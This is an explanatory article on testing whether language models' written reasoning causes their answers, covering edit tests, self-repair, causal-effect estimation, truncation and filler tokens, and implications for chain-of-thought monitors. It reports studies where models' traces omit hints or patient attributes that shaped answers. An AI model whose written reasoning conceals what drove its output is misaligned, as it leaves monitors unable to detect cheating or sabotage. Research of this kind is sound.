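# Self-repair of edited reasoning traces in tests of whether chain of thought causes answers

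## What editing a reasoning trace is meant to show

Many language models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. The steps appear to lead to the answer, and whether they really do is an empirical question. One way to investigate it is to change the trace partway through, let the model continue from the changed text, and see whether the answer changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this by cutting traces short, rewording them and inserting mistakes, and many researchers have since built on these tests.

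Models often correct errors introduced by an edit, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a model gives its original answer after an edit, it may not have used the edited text, or it may have used the text and corrected the error.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Take a small question: there are 3 boxes of 4 pens, plus 5 loose pens, so how many pens are there? A model might produce this, one token at a time:

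> Each of the 3 boxes holds 4 pens. 3 x 4 = 12. Then add the loose pens: 12 + 5 = 17. Answer: 17.

The model generates the 12 and the 17 by the same process, rather than having a separate part of the program do the reasoning and pass on a result. When it generates the 17, its input contains both the question and the steps, so it can produce the same text in at least two ways. It can take the 12 from the trace and add 5, or it can work from the 3, the 4 and the 5 in the question without using the written 12.

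On harder problems, a model can't go straight from the question to the answer. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a Transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through it, though the problem about three boxes of pens needs far fewer steps than that.

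Anyone can get a trace from an ordinary model by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question, but developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) required the model to write its reasoning before its answer and rewarded correct final answers, but put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them.

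Whether a model was trained to reason or merely prompted to affects how far its trace can be trusted. Korbak and colleagues argue that a prompted model's steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes, whereas training of the kind Guo and colleagues used shapes the trace only according to how it contributes to a rewarded answer. The difference matters even more to someone who plans to edit the trace, because this training has rewarded the model for catching errors in its own text.

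### Faithfulness is neither correctness nor influence

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues use an earlier definition, that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can yet observe that process directly in a large model, so most tests look for behaviour that would be strange if the trace were accurate.

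Whether a trace is faithful is separate from whether it is correct. A trace is wrong but faithful if the model multiplies badly, writes "3 x 4 = 14", adds 5 to that result and answers 19. Another model might get 17 directly from the question and write out correct working that it never used, in which case its trace is correct but unfaithful.

Models also produce plausible but unfaithful traces when the prompt isn't designed to bias them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered No in 198 of 200 runs, and in the trace the paper prints, it argued sensibly from hemispheres. When the two places were swapped, it still answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In the trace printed for that version,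 it argued instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards No first and found a geographical argument afterwards. Arcuschin and colleagues allow, however, that the change of wording may have altered which facts the model recalled.

People also confuse faithfulness with influence on the answer, and some papers build this confusion into their definitions. *LIFT* (2025), which describes a training method, calls a trace faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps. *CASE* (2026) also requires that the question affect the answer only through the trace. By that standard, a model that goes back to the question to check a doubtful step is less than faithful, which seems odd. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two definitions,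 one about whether the steps agree with each other and one about whether later steps change when an experimenter alters earlier ones. Neither is quite the same as whether the trace gives a true account of the model's reasoning.

A reasoning trace can be faithful without influencing the answer, or the reverse. For example, a model might multiply 3 by 4 and add 5 internally, then accurately write down those steps without using the written text to reach its answer. More generally, Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be faithful.

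*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which the model needs the trace but the trace omits part of what decided the answer. The study used difficult medical diagnoses and counted a trace as necessary when the model, made to answer without one, had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer. It also compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. Among correct responses with a necessary trace, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19%, and one clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model could need the written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then factor in the patient's age in a single pass without writing it down.

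Testing for influence doesn't establish faithfulness, but it is still useful, mostly for monitoring. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's trace and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test or sabotage a task. If the model can do the relevant thinking without the text, a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that the model is behaving well. If a dangerous plan is so complicated that the model has to write parts of it down, the monitor can detect those parts. Korbak and colleagues therefore list editing the trace among the measurements worth making, and suggest that a low rate of changed answers could mean the reasoning is "more confabulated or performative". The results of Bürger and colleagues show that influence may not be enough for monitoring, since a trace that the model needs for its answer may still omit what the monitor is looking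 for.

### Hint tests

Another common test leaves the trace alone and changes the question. The experimenter adds a hint about the answer, confirms that it influences the model, and checks whether the trace mentions it. In tests by the AI developer Anthropic, its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models whose parameters anyone can download and found that in 11.8% of the cases where the hint influenced the model, neither the trace nor the visible answer acknowledged it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that failing to mention a hint is not enough to call a trace unfaithful. The difficulty of the hint also matters. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a study by the independent AI evaluator METR, some hints were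 too complex for the models to use without written reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with such hints, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

A hint test checks whether the trace omits something that influenced the answer. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* calls the early work of this kind observational. An edit test intervenes on the trace itself, changing the written steps while holding the question fixed to see what happens to the answer. The diagnosis model of Bürger and colleagues could fail a hint test and pass an edit test.

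### Editing the pen problem

An edit is any change an experimenter makes to a trace by cutting, rewording, replacing or inserting text. In the pen problem, the experimenter replaces "3 x 4 = 12" with "3 x 4 = 14", deletes everything after it, and has the model go on from there. The text the model then writes is the continuation. Making such an edit requires control over the raw text. Han, Lee and Do (2026) found this hard to get with commercial models in *RFEval*, a benchmark built on inserted reasoning. Some of these models verify that nobody has altered their reasoning. When Han and colleagues supplied the reasoning in a separate message instead, models often treated it as the user's words rather than their own.

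If the model builds on the 14, the answer should be 19. Here are three continuations it might write:

| Text after "3 x 4 = 14." | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Wait, 3 x 4 is 12, not 14. So 12 + 5 = 17." | 17 |
| "Then add the 5 loose pens, which makes 17." | 17 |
| "Then add the loose pens: 14 + 5 = 19." | 19 |

The continuation that ends in 19 is uptake, because it builds on the edited content. Both continuations that end in 17 are self-repair, which is any return to the model's original answer after an edit that should have led to a different one. The one that begins with "Wait" is an explicit correction, and the other is a silent recovery because nothing in its text marks the 14 as wrong.

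(The term has an older use in research on the insides of neural networks. When researchers delete one component of a network, later components sometimes make up for the loss, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this self-repair too. The mechanism is different, but the trap is similar. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains, the compensation can make the deleted component look less important than it was.)

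The usual rule is that the model used the edited text if its answer changed and did not use it if the answer stayed the same. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, state the second half explicitly, writing that when the model recovers the correct answer, the written chain "did not causally determine the output". Han and colleagues score influence by a similar rule, under which an inserted argument has causal influence only if the model's subsequent reasoning or its final answer takes a different position from before. A model that explains exactly what is wrong with the inserted argument and returns to its original view therefore scores zero for influence.

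In the continuation that begins with "Wait", the edit plainly changed what the model wrote next, since the model wrote "not 14" because the edited trace contained 14. The model then returned to 17, so the false step did not determine the answer, but this doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. It may have used the corrected 12 to reach 17, as someone monitoring the trace would hope.

An answer of 17 with no mention of the error is harder to interpret. The model may have worked from the question all along and never used the written product, or it may have detected the error and corrected it internally. Neither the answer nor the text can distinguish these possibilities. An answer of 19 is also less decisive than it looks, because it shows that a false number can change the answer, but not that the model relied on the 12 in the unedited trace. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) raise both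 concerns in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* When the answer changes, the model may simply have been re-reading a transcript that no longer made sense. When it doesn't change, the information may have travelled by an internal route.

This matters because recoveries can be common. Jia and Mu edited traces from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, and used a model to sort 21,238 continuations. In 27.8%, the error carried through to a wrong answer. Another 26.9% contained a correction, and 45.3% continued as though the edited step were not there, which is called bypass. The split between correction and bypass changed considerably with the instructions given to the sorting model. But a test based only on answers would count all 72.2% as cases where the text was not used, including the corrections.

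Reasoning models more often reach the right answer despite an edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved, and the models usually still reached the right answer. Jia and Mu tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, only 2.7% of its continuations ended in a wrong answer, against 22.3% for Gemma. The comparison is rough, since Jia and Mu edited the steps that the DeepSeek model writes after its main thinking section, and kept only the longer examples. Judged by answers alone, the DeepSeek model would seem to use its written steps far less than Gemma does. Yet 46.0% of its continuations were labelled as corrections, which it could hardly have made without reading the edited steps.

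## Which causal effect the test measures

Judging Gemma and the DeepSeek model by their answers alone is misleading because the share of changed answers depends on both how often a model built on the edited text and how much doing so affected its answers. Separating these requires causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. The graph for an edit test includes the question, the edited step, the continuation and the answer. Any text before the edit stays the same throughout, so it can count as part of the question. In the pen problem, the question has an arrow to the step, since the model wrote "3 x 4 = 12" after reading about the boxes. Both the question and the step have arrows to the continuation. All three have arrows to the answer, since they are all in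 the model's input when it answers. The step can therefore affect the answer directly or through the continuation.

When the experimenter replaces 12 with 14 in a step, the question no longer influences that step, and the model generates everything after it as usual. Traces in which the model wrote 14 on its own would be much weaker evidence that the step affects the answer, because a confusing question could have caused both the 14 and the wrong answer.

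McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define two effects for the layers of a neural network, and the definitions carry over to written steps. The total effect of an edit is its effect on the answer when the model regenerates the continuation. The direct effect is its effect when the experimenter keeps the original continuation and has the model generate only the answer. Since models sample their text, both are differences between probabilities:

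> Total effect = P(answer changes, step edited, new continuation) − P(answer changes, step kept, new continuation)
>
> Direct effect = P(answer changes, step edited, old continuation) − P(answer changes, step kept, old continuation)

Self-repair reduces the total effect. The model can write a correction such as "Wait, 3 x 4 is 12" only when it generates new reasoning after the edit, not when the test keeps the old continuation.

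The direct effect can be small for a different reason. In the pen problem, the old continuation contains "Then add the loose pens: 12 + 5 = 17", so a model that has just read "3 x 4 = 14" can still copy the 17. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports this kind of copying in small Qwen models on school maths problems. Accuracy was 0.14 when the models had to answer after two steps and 0.27 after three, and it reached 0.56 only with the complete chain. The models were apparently working towards the answer as they wrote, but when given a finished chain, they mostly copied the answer it stated. A direct effect near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't use the step while writing.

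The direct effect is more informative when the text held fixed doesn't already contain the influence under study. Bürger and colleagues added a fact about the patient to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. They then measured how much the answer changed at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for one clinical attribute, so most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning. Mediation experiments go further and set the written text and the model's internal state separately.

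### How self-repair dilutes the result

Most edit tests regenerate the continuation and report the answer-change rate, the share of edited traces that end in a different answer from the unedited trace. Let u be the share of edited traces that show uptake, and let f be the share of traces with uptake whose answer changes. In the remaining traces, the model corrected or bypassed the edit. Suppose the answers in these traces change only as often as they would have without the edit.

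That background rate is rarely zero, since a model that samples its text can reach a different answer on a second try. A sham edit measures it: the experimenter cuts the trace at the same point, keeps the original content, and lets the model continue. If s is the answer-change rate after a sham edit, then

> answer-change rate = u·f + (1 − u)·s

Suppose a sham edit changes 5% of answers and the real edit changes 14%. Very different models could produce that result:

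| Uptake share (u) | Change rate after uptake (f) | Changes from uptake (u·f) | Other changes ((1 − u)·s) | Answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

Any pair of u and f for which u·(f − 0.05) equals 0.09 fits the data equally well. The model may rarely build on the false step but nearly always change its answer when it does (u = 0.10), or it may nearly always build on the step but seldom change its answer (u = 0.90). Without labels on the continuations, we can conclude only that uptake was at least about 9.5%.

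Always choosing the most likely token removes random sampling but makes the problem of the background rate worse. Bürger and colleagues point out that even an irrelevant change to a prompt can alter a few tokens, after which the two texts drift apart. An irrelevant change to a trace can do the same. A sham edit leaves the text identical, so without random sampling it should reproduce the original answer. As a result, s is near zero, and all the drift is counted as an effect of the edit.

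Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients don't take the drug a trial assigned to them. Intention-to-treat analysis compares all patients by assignment, which gives the effect of being offered the drug. *Synthetic estimation for the complier average causal effect* (2019) describes this effect as "diluted". In tests of reasoning traces, editing the trace corresponds to assigning the drug, and uptake corresponds to taking it. Models given the unedited trace have no false step to build on, like patients in a control group who can't get the drug.

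### Correcting for dilution

The correction that trial statisticians use is a simple ratio:

> (answer-change rate − s) / u

This comes to 0.90 when u is 0.10, and to 0.10 when u is 0.90. It equals f − s, the amount by which uptake raises the chance of a changed answer. In a trial, this quantity is called the complier average causal effect. *Complier General Causal Effect in Randomized Controlled Trials with One-Sided Noncompliance* (2025) credits Imbens and Angrist (1994) with the first results on how to estimate it.

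The ratio is valid only if the edit affects the answer solely through uptake. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the corresponding assumption in trials the exclusion restriction. A model could easily violate it. The 14 might lead it to recheck the whole problem and revise its reading of the number of boxes. Its answer would then change without any uptake, but the ratio would still count the change as uptake.

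Small violations cause large errors when uptake is rare. In the case where u is 0.10, if answers change in 8% of traces without uptake instead of 5%, the overall answer-change rate rises to 0.167 and the ratio becomes 0.117/0.10, or 1.17. This error is obvious because a difference between two rates can't exceed 1, but with slightly different numbers it would go unnoticed.

The uptake share, which comes from labels on text, also has to be accurate. If a labeller misses half the cases of uptake, the ratio doubles. A model may also repair its reasoning after uptake. For example, it may add 5 to the 14, flag the resulting 19 as possibly wrong, and start again. Such a case counts as uptake with an unchanged answer, so it lowers f.

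Even when the assumptions hold, the result applies only to traces where the model used the edited value, 14. It doesn't show what would have happened in the other traces if the model had used the 14 instead of correcting it. Those may be the traces where the model's output depended most on the written steps, since it corrected the error there.

### Why discarding the recoveries can mislead

Comparing only the traces with uptake to the sham edits is not a fair substitute for the ratio, because uptake happens after the edit and is more likely on some problems than on others. Jia and Mu found that the inserted error carried through to a wrong answer in 33.5% of continuations after an early edit, 27.4% after a middle one, and 22.5% after a late one. The rate varied even more by type of problem. After late edits with three or four steps remaining, it was 38.1% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks,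 and 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The mix of problems can even reverse a trend. Among all edits with three or four steps remaining, errors carried through slightly more often after late edits (30.6%) than after early ones (29.4%). Jia and Mu explain that late edits with so few steps left were usually in short traces, which came disproportionately from the harder tasks.

A sample restricted to uptake cases will therefore tend to contain too many hard problems, on which the model's answer is likely to be unstable even without the edit. Suppose a test has 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and the inserted number does not affect the answer. Resampling alone changes the answer on none of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. The model builds on the inserted number in 10 easy traces and 90 hard ones. The answer changes in 36% of those 100 uptake cases. After a sham edit,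 it changes in 40 of all 200 cases, or 20%. Comparing the two rates suggests that the edit has an effect of 16 percentage points, although its true effect is zero.

The corrected ratio is correctly zero here, because it compares all 200 edited traces with all 200 sham edits and the rate is 20% in both. Comparing each uptake case with sham edits of the same trace would also remove this distortion. The equivalent mistake in trials is per-protocol analysis, which compares only the patients who followed their instructions. *A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* notes that this analysis is known to be subject to selection bias.

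### Backup causes

Even a perfect measurement of the total effect would miss some causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so an experimenter who removed one throw at a time would conclude that neither broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle, but stopping her would still leave it broken because Billy's throw is a backup.

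In the pen problem, a model might use its written 12 to reach 17, but recompute 3 × 4 from the question if an experimenter changes the 12. The edit then has zero total effect on the answer, even though the model used the step in the original run.

Bürger and colleagues give a medical version with numbers, in which a model always reaches the correct diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value and does so half the time when it doesn't. The total effect of the value is 0.5. The model might rely on the value in every case, even though other evidence would have been enough in half of them, or it might rely on the value half the time and ignore it otherwise. The experiment gives the same result either way, so the total effect sets only a minimum on how often the model used the value. The experiment also can't show which individual answers the value influenced.

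A test can expose a backup by disabling it first. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) score each step of a trace by slightly altering its numbers and having the model answer straight after the step. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects on the model's probability of giving its original answer.

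Suppose the pen trace includes the line "Check: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12". Altering this line may have no effect while the earlier line "3 x 4 = 12" is intact. But if the earlier line has been changed to "3 x 4 = 14", the check may be the only thing that keeps the model's answer at 17. If altering the check has an effect of 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, the average is 0.4, whereas a test on the intact trace alone would give 0.

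Even by this more generous measure, Zhao and colleagues found that many steps had almost no effect. On a set of competition maths problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, scored 0.005 or less. But the model can still see the question during the test, so it may be able to recompute a number from the question even after earlier steps are altered.

### Self-repair inside networks

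Interpretability researchers found backups when they began removing parts of networks. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. Each layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for every possible next token. They could therefore calculate a layer's direct contribution to the leading token's score and compare it with how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output.

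When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, the leading token's score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution for most prompts and layers, even though later layers may also depend on the removed one. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less after the removal. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

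*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures repair for single attention heads, the components of an attention layer. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

Some self-repair happens without another component taking over. Before computing the scores, the model rescales its running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of the repair to this alone. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies another possible cause. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous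 layer has just added, even when nothing has been removed. Because the strength of the cancellation depends on the earlier layer's output, removing that layer probably removes some of the cancellation too, which would make the damage look smaller.

One advantage of editing traces rather than networks is that researchers can read any explicit correction. But the direct effect is easier to interpret in a network, where it is calculated by adding up outputs, than in a trace, where the old continuation usually states the answer.

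### Whether near-zero necessity rules out backups

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, argue that backups can't explain the lowest results. They had 16 models write out their reasoning, deleted one sentence at a time, and asked for the answer again with the other sentences still in place. They call the share of deletions that changed the answer "necessity". Necessity was 0.1% when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative.

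Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that redundant reasoning could produce a low necessity score, but they offer a proof that it didn't. Suppose a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient. Deleting one sentence can disrupt at most 1/k of the routes, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They infer from the measured necessity of 0.1% that the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes to a binary classification of a film review. They consider this absurd and conclude that the reasoning was decorative.

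If necessity is at most 1/k, then k, the number of routes, is at most 1/necessity, which here is 1,000. Basu and Chakraborty write the inequality correctly but misread 1,000 as the minimum number of routes. The inequality would also hold if there were only two.

The premise has a problem as well, because the share of routes disrupted is not the share of answers changed. If a model has two routes and either is sufficient, disrupting one leaves the answer alone. Necessity is then 0, far below the permitted maximum of one half. With a single backup, the relation is

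> necessity = (chance that the deletion breaks the written route) × (chance that the backup then fails)

If every deletion broke the written route, a backup that worked 99.9% of the time would produce a necessity of 0.1%. If only one deletion in ten broke it, a backup that worked 99% of the time would produce the same necessity. The backups could also be less reliable if there were several of them. With three independent backups that each worked 90% of the time, at least one would work 99.9% of the time.

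The prompt for the deletion test included the film review again, which made the review an obvious candidate for a reliable backup when GPT-5.4's reasoning was deleted. One review called its film "very, very slow", and a model hardly needs its earlier reasoning to classify that. Basu and Chakraborty also gave GPT-5.4 one sentence of its reasoning at a time, and it recovered its answer 98.2% of the time, but that prompt included the review too, so the sentence may have contributed nothing. Basu and Chakraborty cite consistent results from shuffled reasoning as evidence that models weren't compensating for the deletions. But shuffling leaves the review and every sentence available, so a model with a backup should perform just as well on that test.

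The reasoning on film reviews may still be decorative, as the paper concluded. DeepSeek-V3.2, another model with low necessity on this task, did about as well when it answered without reasoning, which is better evidence of decoration than counting routes.

Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of school maths problems right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when it could reason first, so it clearly needed its written reasoning. Yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, and suggest that the structure of the reasoning helps while its particular content doesn't. A more ordinary explanation is that later sentences repeated or used the deleted result and could serve as a backup. The test kept those sentences, so it measured something close to the deleted sentence's direct effect on the answer.

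## Truncation, paraphrase and inserted mistakes

If Basu and Chakraborty had also removed the sentences after each deletion and let the model write new ones, they would have measured the deletion's total effect. The result of an edit test depends on both the edit and what the model can read and write afterward.

### What each edit allows

To truncate the pen trace, an experimenter cuts it after "3 x 4 = 12" and adds a phrase such as "The answer is", so that the model answers next. The model can still add the 5 internally, or work out everything from the question, but it can't write a correction before answering. Replacing the trace with filler, such as a row of dots, also forces an immediate answer. After paraphrasing a trace or inserting a mistake, an experimenter usually removes the text that follows the edit and has the model continue from there. The model can then repair the trace in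 writing as well as internally.

| Edit | What the experimenter changes | What the model may write before answering | Repair this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Removes the end of the trace | Nothing | Hidden recomputation |
| Filler | Replaces the trace with empty text | Nothing | Hidden recomputation, spread over more tokens |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace up to some point | The rest of the trace | Written or hidden, if the rewording lost something |
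| Inserted mistake | Makes one step false and removes what follows | The rest of the trace | Explicit correction, silent recovery or bypass |

Truncation limits a model to hidden recomputation only if the model can't write any more reasoning. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of reasoning models' traces and added a cue such as "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." The models lost almost no accuracy with 75% of the trace, and with 25% they still got nearly half of their originally correct answers right. The paper concludes that later steps contribute little, but it also reports that token use at the 25% cut was about 75% of the original. Unless the paper meant a 75% saving, the models wrote a good deal after the cue, and some of those correct answers came from new written reasoning.

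### Truncation and the area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues ran all four kinds of edit on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question, which averaged four sentences each. After each trace, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the model's probability for each answer letter.

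The truncation test cuts each trace at every sentence boundary, starting with no sentences, and measures how often the model gives the same answer as it did with the complete trace. Plotting this rate against the share of the trace that remains gives a curve that ends at 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between the curve and a flat line at 100%. If truncation never changes the answer, the AOC is 0.

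Suppose that traces of four sentences give these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

If straight lines join the points, the average heights of the four segments are 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Each segment covers a quarter of the trace, so the area under the curve is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.70, and the AOC is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated a separate AOC for each trace length and weighted it by the share of traces with that length. If 60% of traces had four sentences and an AOC of 0.30, and the other 40% had five sentences and an AOC of 0.20, the task's score would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26.

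The score for inserted mistakes works the same way, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis. These are the results for both edits, with the model's accuracy for comparison:

| Task | AOC, truncation | AOC, inserted mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
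| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Lanham and colleagues read a low AOC as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces after its conclusion is settled. On ARC Easy, the model got 96% of questions right without a reasoning trace, so it could recompute nearly any answer after a cut. On AQuA, its accuracy without a trace was 28%, so it could recompute far fewer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that this is why AQuA and LogiQA had the highest AOCs.

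A high AOC doesn't mean the trace helped. On LogiQA, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task ranked second on both measures. The traces often changed the model's answer, but the new answer was wrong about as often as the old one.

The AOC can also be the same for a task on which the answer settles gradually and one on which it settles at the last sentence. (On AQuA, the model seldom reached its final answer before the last two steps.) A cut that lowers the model's confidence in an answer from 90% to 60% doesn't affect the AOC, because the answer stays the same. *LIFT* uses a finer measure, the drop in the answer's log probability when a step and everything after it are removed. In this example, the drop would be ln(0.90) − ln(0.60), or about 0.41. *LIFT* uses truncation rather than insertion as an independent check because inserting an unnatural or inconsistent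 step can disturb the model's later text.

### Inserted mistakes

To insert mistakes, Lanham and colleagues prompted a second model to rewrite one sentence of the trace with an error in it. They replaced the original sentence with the new one, removed everything after it, let the first model continue, and asked for its answer. By their own inspection, at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake. The others may have had no mistake to repair, so an unchanged answer in those cases is weak evidence about whether the model used the step.

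Inserted mistakes changed more answers than truncation did on all eight tasks, even though this test lets the model correct the trace in writing. One likely reason is that a false step pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while a shortened trace leaves it with less information. Another is the background rate of changed answers, which the scores include because Lanham and colleagues had no sham edit to compare with. On ARC Easy, where the scores were 0.07 for mistakes and 0.02 for truncation, a small background rate could account for the whole gap.

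The multiple-choice format can also hide a model's use of an inserted mistake. In the paper's example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct share with four or more is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options. It chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the option closest to its result, as in this example, but 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is. Had the model picked 7.2%, it would have returned to its original answer despite using the mistake, and the test would have counted the trace as unused.

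The scoring also penalises correction. A model that writes "Wait, 3 x 4 is 12" and answers 17 lowers its own score. In *CRoS* (2026), self-correction appeared in 12% of traces when training rewarded a high score on the inserted-mistake test, compared with 18% when training rewarded only correct answers. Exploration, in which the model tries out alternatives, fell from 80% to 31%. Rewarding the truncation score shortened the traces from an average of 1,890 tokens to 350 and reduced the share of steps that were informative. A model with such a short trace loses a lot when an experimenter cuts any of it.

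### Filler and hidden recomputation

A trace could help simply by giving the model more tokens to compute over, regardless of the trace's content. To check this, Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task and fell slightly on some.

This result no longer holds for many newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mostly easy competition maths problems without reasoning first. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Dots, dummy Latin text and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites a larger gain on questions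 that require chaining three facts, where 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

The gains depend heavily on the model, the task and the filler. Greenblatt found that filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B on a counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task. On multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, but lists of words such as animal and fruit names brought accuracy close to zero. The paper suggests that some filler changes how the model responds as well as giving it room to compute.

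In edit tests, truncation therefore removes both the content of the later steps and the tokens that the model could have used for hidden computation. A continuation can also help a model recover even when its words have nothing to do with the recovery. So far, these effects are small compared with those of real reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 91% of Greenblatt's problems when it could write out its steps, so filler supplied roughly 6 of the 46 percentage points that reasoning added.

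### Whether larger models use their traces less

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, the two answers matched more often for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 13-billion-parameter model. On sets of addition problems, they matched more often as models got larger and as the problems got easier. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models "produce less faithful reasoning" on most of the tasks.

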